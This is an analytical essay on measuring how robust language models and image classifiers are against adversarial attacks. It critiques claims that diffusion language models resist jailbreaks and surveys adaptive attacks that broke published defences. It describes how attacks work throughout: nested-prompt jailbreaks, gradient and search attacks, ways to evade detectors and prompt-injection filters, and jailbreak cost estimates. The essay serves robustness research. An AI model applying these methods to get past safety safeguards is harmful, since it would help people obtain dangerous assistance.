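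He and colleagues then tried three black-box attacks. In PAIR, a language model writes a prompt and improves it based on the target's answers. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of reusable strategies. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and puts it inside a larger task. On HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, all three attacks did worse against three diffusion models than against OpenAI's GPT-4o, a left-to-right model from 2024. PAIR succeeded on 35% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, AutoDAN-Turbo on 11% and ReNeLLM on 46%. Against Dream-7B, another diffusion model, none succeeded on more than 6%.

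So attacks with no gradient to lose also did badly, as the view predicts.

### The stepwise-reduction argument

To explain these results, He and colleagues propose that every denoising step moves the text closer to being safe. Let S be the set of safe texts, which they approximate as all texts made up entirely of words from a list of safe words. Let xₜ be the text when t denoising steps remain. Because the process is random, xₜ has a probability distribution, and its distance from safety is the probability that it lies outside S:

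D(xₜ, S) = 1 − P(xₜ is in S)

If the model is equally likely to produce one safe text and two unsafe ones, the distance is 2/3. The central assumption is that each step multiplies this distance by a factor αₜ that is less than 1, or by something smaller still:

D(xₜ₋₁, S) ≤ αₜ D(xₜ, S)

Now suppose an attack has pushed the distance up to at most δ, with n steps still to go. Applying the inequality n times gives the main result, Proposition 3.3:

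D(x₀, S) ≤ δ × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ

Here x₀ is the finished text. He and colleagues used 32 denoising steps. If every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.9³², so about 3.4% of the original distance remains. Even an attack that made an unsafe text certain at the start would then succeed at most 3.4% of the time. An attack that takes effect with 16 steps left could succeed up to 18.5% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the size of the factors. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, 72% of the distance remains after 32 steps. The assumption requires only that each factor be below 1, so by itself it guarantees almost nothing about the final text.

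The results also put a lower bound on the factors. He and colleagues use the attack's success rate by keyword matching as a stand-in for the distance, and GCG finished at 37% on that measure. Since the distance can't start above 1, the 32 factors must have averaged at least 0.97, so the protection was much weaker than in the example with 0.9.

### Whether the steps make the text safer

The proposition follows easily from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether the assumption is true. He et al. motivate the assumption, without deriving it, by comparing denoising to a physical system settling into a likely state, with safety training determining which states are likely. But an attacker's prompt also affects which texts are likely. If the most likely reply to a particular prompt is harmful, denoising will move towards that reply.

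Their empirical support comes from sampling ten responses at each denoising step and recording the share that contained no refusal phrase. For GCG's prompts on LLaDA-1.5, this share fell as denoising went on. But early in the process the model predicts many tokens at once, independently of each other, so a response filled in at that stage may be garbled. If the garbling breaks up a refusal phrase, keyword matching counts the response as a successful attack. The measured success rate could then fall because the refusals become readable, even if the model was going to refuse from the start.

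Some evidence supports this explanation. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, compared the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words before the model had filled in any tokens. In three diffusion models, this comparison was enough to distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary safety training could therefore account for much of the resistance, without any correction during generation.

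Completing each partly finished text and judging the result wouldn't settle the question either. If 16% of all runs end in harm, the average chance of a harmful ending is 16% at every step from first to last, because each average covers the same runs. A falling curve can only come from comparing provisional guesses with finished answers. That comparison could show that stopping early would be more dangerous, but only if a reliable judge scored the guesses for harm.

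A more direct test would be to change the number of denoising steps while holding everything else fixed. If denoising corrects harmful starts, GCG should succeed less often as the number of steps goes up.

LLaDA also has fewer chances to correct itself than the argument suggests. In Nie and colleagues' sampling procedure, tokens never change once kept, and only the guesses that are masked again can be revised. With 128 tokens and 32 steps, about four tokens become permanent at each step. Li and colleagues showed the effect of permanent tokens by fixing an agreeable opening in place, which raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 76.9 percentage points.

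Other diffusion models can revise more. *NAVIRA* (2026) contrasts LLaDA and Dream with ReMDM, a sampling method that can mask any token again, including those from earlier steps. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes a newer model, LLaDA2.1, which rechecks its filled-in tokens after each step and replaces a token if the model gives a different one a high enough probability. The argument about correcting a harmful start fits these systems better than the ones He and colleagues tested.

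### Whether the comparisons are fair

The comparison between 16% and 50% mixes two ways of measuring. Wang and colleagues got 50% by keyword matching, and 42% when GPT-4 judged the answers. By keyword matching, LLaDA-1.5 scored 37%, so the gap on that measure is 13 percentage points instead of 34. The requests also differed, because Wang and colleagues used 100 from an older set called AdvBench.

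The order in which LLaDA generates tokens may also matter. For the instruction-following version of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues divide the reply into blocks and generate the blocks from left to right, so tokens can be filled in any order only within a block. If LLaDA-1.5 ran this way in the GCG test, it had to finish the opening of its reply before starting later blocks. The 16% would then be only weak evidence about diffusion models that can fill in a whole reply in any order.

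GCG can score even lower on a model that isn't a diffusion model. On the same benchmark, though with a different judge, Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of 80% for GCG on Vicuna-13B and 3% on Llama-2-7B, both of which generate text from left to right. PAIR, which uses no gradient, scored 0% on the Llama model. Llama-2-7B was not really hard to attack, though, because a third attack, which combined a hand-written prompt with random search, succeeded on 90% of the requests. The reasoning above would have led to the opposite conclusion, since both kinds of attack had failed.

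The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of how the models generate text, because GPT-4o also differs from the diffusion models in its training and general ability. A fairer test would compare a diffusion model with a left-to-right model of the same size, trained on the same data and given the same safety training.

The AutoDAN-Turbo results suggest that the model's ability matters. On HarmBench, asking LLaDA-1.5 directly for harmful content worked 20% of the time, but AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts worked only 11% of the time. Of the responses to those prompts, 71% contained no refusal phrase, so most were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Perhaps the elaborate prompts confused a fairly small model or distracted it from the request. In either case, the attack was poorly suited to its target, and its failure is weak evidence about whether denoising corrects harmful text.

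The results on LLaDA-1.5 with JailbreakBench show how different the two measures can be:

| Attack | Success by keyword matching | Success by language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19% | 10% |
| GCG | 37% | 16% |
| PAIR | 63% | 16% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 63% | 16% |
| ReNeLLM | 97% | 64% |
| Request nested in a larger task | 93% | 87% |

According to the judge, GCG succeeded on only six more requests out of 100 than asking directly did. The attack barely affected the model, so the test can't show how the model would respond to a strong attack. Keyword matching is also unreliable in general. When Chao and colleagues compared it with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 responses, the two agreed only 56% of the time, and keyword matching wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless responses as successful attacks.

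### The prompts that got through

The last row of the table is the counterexample that He and colleagues found to their own argument. ReNeLLM's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 stayed high throughout denoising, while the rates for the other attacks fell. They suspected this was because ReNeLLM places the harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking task. When they used only this nesting, without rewriting the request or optimizing anything, the prompts succeeded on 87% of the JailbreakBench requests and 79% of the HarmBench requests.

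For these prompts, the product of the factors was close to 1, so the denoising steps barely reduced the distance from safety. The 93% keyword rate implies that the factors averaged at least 0.998.

The proposition doesn't rule this out, because it treats an attack as a single push, after which denoising goes on reducing the distance. But a prompt stays in front of the model at every step. The factors therefore depend on the prompt, and the final bound for a prompt x is really

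δ(x) × α₁(x) × α₂(x) × … × αₙ(x)

An attacker can look for prompts that make all the factors close to 1. An evaluator cannot infer anything about the factors for other kinds of prompts from small factors for GCG's prompts.

He and colleagues suggest that the model first lays out the structure of the larger task and then fills it in. Once that structure is in place, the surrounding text makes harmful content harder to suppress in later steps. If this is right, the model's ability to use the text on both sides of a gap, which should help it correct itself, helps the attack instead.

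An attack can succeed even when the distance falls. In an appendix, He and colleagues report that the distance also fell steadily for ReNeLLM on the original LLaDA model. ReNeLLM still succeeded on 63% of the JailbreakBench requests to that model.

The nested prompts also worked on Gemini Diffusion, a commercial model from Google. The researchers had to enter the prompts by hand, so they tried only ten requests, each up to five times, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Five of the ten succeeded. This shows that the model's defences can fail, but the sample is so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If all requests were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of success in five attempts would correspond to about 13% per attempt.

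Dream-7B held up better against the nested prompts, which succeeded on only 33% of the JailbreakBench requests and 14% of the HarmBench requests. However, DIJA, an attack that controls part of the text the model is denoising, succeeded on 90% of the JailbreakBench requests. DIJA requires more access than most users of a commercial service have, so Dream-7B may still be fairly robust against attackers who can only send prompts.

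GCG reached 16% on LLaDA-1.5 and the nested prompts reached 87%, so the evaluation gap is at least 71 percentage points under any threat model that lets the attacker choose the whole prompt. LLaDA-1.5 may still be hard to attack with an optimized suffix, which would matter if the attacker could control only the suffix.

### When noise gives a guarantee

Randomness does protect some systems, and there is a proof for one well-studied case, randomized smoothing. This method turns any image classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

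Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change the image without changing the answer. Suppose f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

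Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then r is about 0.64. For comparison, changing 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each moves an image a distance of about 1.

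The proof works because changing the image only shifts the centre of a cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier f would lose the most votes for a shift of length d. With two classes, the probability of the original answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. In the example above, a shift of 0.4 would lower the probability from 90% to about 68%, which is still a majority. No classifier that starts with the same 90% can do worse, so no attack can either.

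Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the classifier was right 67% of the time. For 49% of the photographs, its answer was right and the method certified that it would stay right under any change of length up to 0.5. More noise gives protection over larger distances but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, the classifier was right only 44% of the time, and the method certified 12% of the photographs at a distance of 3. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph, took 110 seconds, and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

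Before anyone had proved a guarantee, other researchers proposed similar techniques because they seemed to work. So a defence can be real even if the only evidence for it is that attacks have failed. But Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences supported by that kind of evidence.

The guarantee holds for any f and covers every change within the distance r, including the one that an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited compute would choose. An evaluator applies it by measuring how f classifies noisy copies of the original image, without running any attack. A similar guarantee for a diffusion language model would need upper limits on δ(x) and the factors αₜ(x) that hold for every prompt in the threat model. He et al. estimated the factors only for particular attacks, and their nested prompts show that no useful limit holds for all prompts to LLaDA-1.5.

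The effect of randomness also depends on where it enters the system. Smoothing adds noise to the input and takes a vote over the results, so a few bad ones are outnumbered. A chatbot that picks its tokens at random adds noise to the output and gives the user a single sample. An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, and each new sample is another chance of a harmful answer. To get a similar benefit to smoothing, the developer would have to run the model several times and compare the answers before showing one to the user.

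Smoothing also shows that a system can be robust without being hard to differentiate. Averaging over the noise makes the class probabilities change smoothly with the image, even if f's output changes abruptly. An attacker can estimate their gradient by averaging over many noisy copies and follow it in the right direction, but still can't change the answer within the distance r, because the noise limits how quickly the probabilities can change.

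## The view that the attack is at fault

A gradient-based attack may also fail because it is a bad attack. On this view, many harmful inputs exist and R* is high, but the measured rate R was low because the search went in useless directions or optimized the wrong objective. The main argument for this view is that, since 2018, researchers have repeatedly repaired failed gradient-based attacks and then broken the systems that had withstood them.

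Most of the early cases involve image classifiers. The attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice and tries to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the classifier still gets right, so a low number means the attack worked.

### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Their developers had argued, without mathematical proof, that the defences would withstand white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. The paper describes three kinds of obfuscated gradient and a way around each.

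A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step that is not differentiable. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in the pixel usually does not change the row, so the derivative is zero. The developers tested the defence with an attack designed for discrete inputs and measured 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with backward-pass approximation, which they introduced in the same study. They used a smooth ramp in place of the encoding on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

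A stochastic gradient depends on random choices that the defence makes when it runs. One defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it. Its developers tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these random patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out the broader attack by averaging the gradient over newly drawn patterns at every step. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten.

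Exploding and vanishing gradients affect defences that run a network many times in a loop. Suppose the defence passes an image x through such a loop, g, and then through a classifier, f. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by searching over a different variable, z, and setting x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

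The loop has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the attacker only has to differentiate f and h. This is called reparameterization.

Attacks did not work perfectly against Defense-GAN, a defence that replaced each image with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found images among the generator's own outputs that looked like the originals but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the real one was imprecise and altered them. A second attack, using backward-pass approximation, succeeded only 45% of the time.

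Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven that did not break completely. The other two of the nine methods had no obfuscated gradients and used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

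### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed serious weaknesses too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and used only well-known techniques to find better attacks on all of them.

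k-Winners-Take-All is a defence designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and the gradient describes only the plateau the attacker is on. The developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this change and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which reveals the slope across many plateaus.

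An accurate gradient doesn't help if the objective is wrong. Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its developers had tried an attack that averaged over the noise, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong answer, which allowed the defence to detect it. They kept the averaging but changed the objective to matching the scores of a normal image from another class. The detection rate fell to 0%, from the 71.4% that the defence's developers had claimed.

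Tramèr and colleagues also warn that backward-pass approximation works only on components that are almost differentiable. Rounding a pixel value qualifies, whereas an agent's choice between sending an email and deleting a file does not. The repairs that worked on image classifiers may therefore not work on agents.

### Purifying images by diffusion

The closest precedent for diffusion language models is diffusion-based purification, a defence that also runs a network many times with fresh randomness along the way. It adds noise to an input image to mask the attacker's changes, then a diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Supporters of the defence argued that denoising moves every image back towards natural images, much as He and colleagues argued that it moves text towards safety.

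PixelDefend, an early purifier, was among the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. Its developers thought that vanishing gradients and the computation needed made attacking the whole system impractical. They claimed 46% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%.

Purifiers based on diffusion models seemed more robust. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2025) attribute much of this apparent robustness to faulty backpropagation and to judging each attack on a single random run.

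On CIFAR-10, a typical purifier takes 100 denoising steps, and storing everything needed to differentiate them takes too much memory. Evaluators therefore used checkpointing, which saves only the image after each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The gradient is exact only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found problems in every earlier implementation:

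- Rounding errors made the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones. In a test on one image, the resulting error after 100 steps was as large as the correct gradient.
- Some purifiers use the original image to guide each denoising step, which gives the attacker's changes a second route to the output. Earlier attacks ignored this route.
- The code for one attack, DiffHammer, saved images from a run with small steps, but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.
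- Most evaluators averaged over only 10 to 20 random runs. The variance kept falling until about 64.

The corrected method, DiffGrad, records the image after every step and can reproduce the exact random noise. It then works backwards through the steps. It recomputes each one with the same noise and timing, differentiates it and discards the intermediate results. The gradient includes the guidance route, and the method processes many random runs in parallel.

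The other problem was that evaluators usually purified the final attacked image only once. Suppose the classifier gets an attacked image wrong on 30% of random runs. A single run will record a failed attack 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaged over many images, the single-run test gives a fair estimate for an attacker with only one try, so Kassis and colleagues go a little too far in calling it statistically invalid. It is misleading when attackers can try again, as they can with a spam filter.

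With the single-run test, correcting the gradients lowered the accuracy of a purifier called DiffPure from 62.11% to 48.05%, and that of a guided purifier called GDMP from 24.53% to 19.53%. Kassis and colleagues then ran each attacked image ten times and counted the attack as successful if any run gave the wrong label. The table shows accuracy under this test on 256 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | DiffPure, earlier gradients | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier gradients | GDMP, corrected |
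|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 37.7% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 27.54% | 7.81% |
| Standard gradient attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 31.05% | 7.03% |

DiffAttack and DiffHammer are attacks designed for purifiers. Their rows give the cleaner comparison, because Kassis and colleagues also switched to a stronger optimizer for the standard attack. Random errors by the purifiers explain little of the drop in accuracy, because the same ten-run test without any attack gave 89.06% accuracy for DiffPure and 91.80% for GDMP.

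Some of the robustness was real. Kassis and colleagues had the classifier label ten purified copies of each input and return the most common label, as in randomized smoothing but without its robustness guarantee. With corrected gradients, the standard attack reduced accuracy to 39.45% for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP. An evaluator who used backward-pass approximation, which had been enough to break PixelDefend, would have measured 72.27% accuracy for DiffPure.

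A new attack also worked against the vote, using smooth changes across neighbouring pixels that the purifier's noise doesn't hide as easily. Accuracy fell to 3.13% for DiffPure and 0.39% for GDMP, even with a vote over 128 copies. But the attack limits the difference from the original image as measured by a perceptual model, not the change to each pixel, so it belongs to a different threat model and doesn't show that the 39.45% was wrong.

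The largest drop in accuracy was for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new image from pure noise and uses the original image only for guidance. The attacker's gradient therefore had to pass through the guidance, and the developers' evaluation had not computed that part properly. The developers reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% using the full gradient and a vote over 128 copies. The attacker has to win the vote, so a single lucky run can't explain the drop.

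Kassis and colleagues argue that these attacks work by steering the denoiser, which is not a fixed filter because the attacked image influences what it does at every step. A prompt similarly influences a diffusion language model, which was one of the weaknesses in the stepwise-reduction argument. But a purifier works on continuous pixel values, so it has an exact gradient for the attacker to recover, while LLaDA has none because its choices are discrete.

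### Defences for language models

Language models have had similar reversals. *Circuit breakers* are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the method, included a test against an attack on the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The attacker can adjust these numbers continuously, without having to find real tokens that match them. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests to a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 9.6% of those to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

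Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspiciously low, because in other fields an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed. They made three changes to the attack:

- They used only the sign of each entry in the gradient, because the original optimizer was very sensitive to step size.
- They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of "x" tokens, which the model tended to continue after it had produced the target phrase.
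- They generated a response after every five steps, 20 in all, and judged each one.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Adding the third brought both to 100%, without any tuning. That last increase reflects both a better attack and more chances to succeed, because a success is counted if any of 20 responses is harmful.

The result shows that the original test was too weak, but circuit breakers may still be useful. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so their attack's success rate doesn't distinguish protected models from unprotected ones. They point out that assuming access to embeddings is unrealistic for closed models, where users can only send text.

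Nasr and colleagues filled part of the gap with an attack that writes ordinary text. It succeeded on 100% of requests to models with circuit breakers, one of the 12 defences they studied. They used four families of attack: gradient descent, reinforcement learning, search by a language model that revises earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best and adapted them.

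Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack 96%. For two defences that use prompts to keep an agent focused on the user's request, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different task to see whether it makes the same tool calls, failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. In the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

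These results are strong evidence that developers use weak tests, but little evidence about gradients. Many of the near-zero rates came from fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack, GCG, on only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They argue that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable because text is discrete and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. This is plausible, and other studies support it, but they did not test it in their own experiments.

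*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests GCG more directly. JBShield checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for attempts to get around safety training, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for GCG on Llama-3-8B, even after modifying GCG's objective to target the defence. Derya and Sunar kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but changed the loss to also suppress the harmful-content signal and the model's internal tendency to refuse. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the strongest. The gradient was therefore usable, and the earlier attack failed because it optimised the wrong objective.

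Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, which checks signs of refusal at several layers and token positions. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The new detector may be much better, but its developers tested it themselves, as JBShield's developers had, and a stronger attack may follow.

### How far the precedents carry

These studies did not just pick easy targets. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence from one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and say they left none out because of the results.

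The defences are still a selected sample, because a new defence usually needs an impressive robustness score to get published. If many teams test their ideas with weak attacks, the ideas that score best will often be the ones on which the attacks happened to fail, so the published scores will be too high on average. A chatbot that samples its tokens at random as part of normal text generation has not gone through the same selection. Failed attempts to break a defence are also less likely to be published, so the literature probably makes defences look easier to break than they are.

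The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences but left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. These systems limit what an agent can do, but they are examples of attacks failing because of how the target works. The underlying model also made a large difference. With a prompt defence called Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% against GPT-5 Mini. The researchers believe that a larger budget would raise the second figure, but they did not test this.

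"Broken" also covers a wide range of outcomes. One of the 13 defences in the 2020 study used specially trained detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. They lowered the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, and using more steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more point. Its developers had overstated its robustness, but it still gave meaningful protection. The precedents are stronger evidence that reported scores are too optimistic than that the defences do nothing.

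It is more doubtful that what holds for image attacks also holds for text. Once researchers repair an image attack, its gradient is usually reliable, so a defence that survives has passed a serious test. This is why the 47% for adversarial training is informative. But GCG often does badly even on ordinary left-to-right models that have no obfuscation to remove, such as GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker might therefore gain very little by restoring a perfect gradient to a diffusion model or an agent.

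This also makes the fault harder to diagnose. With images, a black-box attack beating a white-box one is a strong sign of obfuscated gradients, because the white-box attacker has more information. The same result is weaker evidence with text, where it is common, as when TAP beat GCG on an ordinary Qwen agent. The success of nested prompts on LLaDA-1.5 also doesn't show that GCG's gradient was at fault, since GCG could only add a suffix, and good suffixes may be rare.

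Past failures of defences are best treated as a starting estimate, to be revised according to the quality of the new test. Suppose the record suggests a 90% chance that a new defence is weak, and the attack being tested never succeeds against a strong defence. If the attack would succeed against a weak defence 20% of the time, a failed attack lowers the estimate only to 88%. If it would succeed 95% of the time, a failed attack lowers the estimate to 31%. For a diffusion language model or an agent, even the initial 90% would be a guess, because the record mostly covers image classifiers and protections that developers added to existing models.

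## The view that the cost of an attack is what matters

A gradient-based attack may also fail because its budget was too small. On this view, nearly every system has harmful inputs, so the useful question is how much compute, skill and time an attacker needs to find one. Being hard to differentiate therefore gives a system real protection, even if it doesn't make the system safe, because attackers have to use a search that takes more of these resources.

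Some developers hold this view openly. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on models released that July, that any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safeguards on many different harmful requests. The company aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one.

Let R(B) be the highest success rate that any attacker with budget B could reach. R(B) never falls as B grows, and the R* in the evaluation gap is its value at the largest budget the threat model allows. If breaking a system costs $10,000, it is robust against attackers with $100 but not against attackers with $1 million. Two people who agree about the system can therefore disagree about whether it is robust because they have different attackers in mind.

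### Measuring cost in expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its expert red teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

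This comparison covers only two unnamed systems, so it can't establish a general trend. AISI also found large differences between recent models from different companies, and between kinds of request to the same model. Models with downloadable weights were jailbroken quickly, since users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

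The improvement followed new layers of protection, such as separate models that monitor conversations, and had no stated connection with gradients. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

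The published times for 2026 are less exact. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These times can't be compared with the 7-hour figure to show a trend, because they concern hacking rather than biology.

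OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. These refusal rates measure how the models handle a given set of attacks, and are weak evidence of the cost of finding a new one.

### Measuring cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the cost of jailbreaks in dollars in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, along with 500 that an experienced red teamer chose by hand. The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75%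 of the requests in at least one of these five domains. The minimum of $14,000 in the table comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
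| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The prices for the two weaker models are probably too high. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average and wouldn't count as universal.

The $14,000 is a statistical minimum for an attacker who draws from the same collection of building blocks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses or use its internals, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The two highest prices were therefore estimated without the kinds of attack most likely to lower them.

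### Why a high measured cost may offer little protection

One objection is that, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a few days of GPU time is not the kind of hardness on which cryptography relies. An attacker who tries every possible 128-bit key needs up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, which would take about 10 trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. The 40-fold increase that AISI measured equals a little over five extra bits, and developers had to build new safeguards to achieve it.

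But a defence doesn't need to hold forever to be useful. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix the weaknesses it finds, so longer attacks are easier to stop. AISI also argues that delay gives society an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Monitoring works only if the attacker uses the company's service, though. Someone running GCG on a downloaded model can search for months without anyone noticing.

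A more serious objection is that evaluators usually measure the cost of one attack, while real attackers can choose the cheapest. The cost of breaking a system is the minimum over all attacks:

cost of breaking the system = min over attacks a of cost(a)

If GCG fails after $1,000 of compute, the evaluator learns only that success with GCG would have cost more than $1,000 on that run. A different attack might succeed for less. On LLaDA-1.5, for example, nested prompts required no search and did far better than GCG.

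FAR.AI's results show how much the attacker's expertise matters. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those an expert chose. At those rates, an expert would test an average of 1.3 combinations to find one, instead of about 16. However, the $58 doesn't include the expert's pay, which could easily be more than that for a single hour.

GPT-5.6 is a clearer example. FAR.AI estimated from random search that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000, yet AISI's experts had found some within hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $2,400. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI tested the model before launch and OpenAI then fixed the attacks. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (counted in Nvidia A100 chips) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, though some of that work may have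 come after AISI's tests. Still, a large search budget evidently doesn't guarantee that human attackers will need a large budget.

Attackers can also switch targets. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 could give equally useful help with an attack, that help would cost $58, however well Anthropic had protected Claude.

Finally, an attacker may need to pay for the search only once. If finding a jailbreak costs C and each use costs c, the average cost over m uses is

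C/m + c

If a $14,000 search finds a jailbreak that is used for 1,000 requests, the search adds $14 to the cost of each. The jailbreak can also spread to people who couldn't have found it themselves, so using an attack may take much less skill than discovering it.

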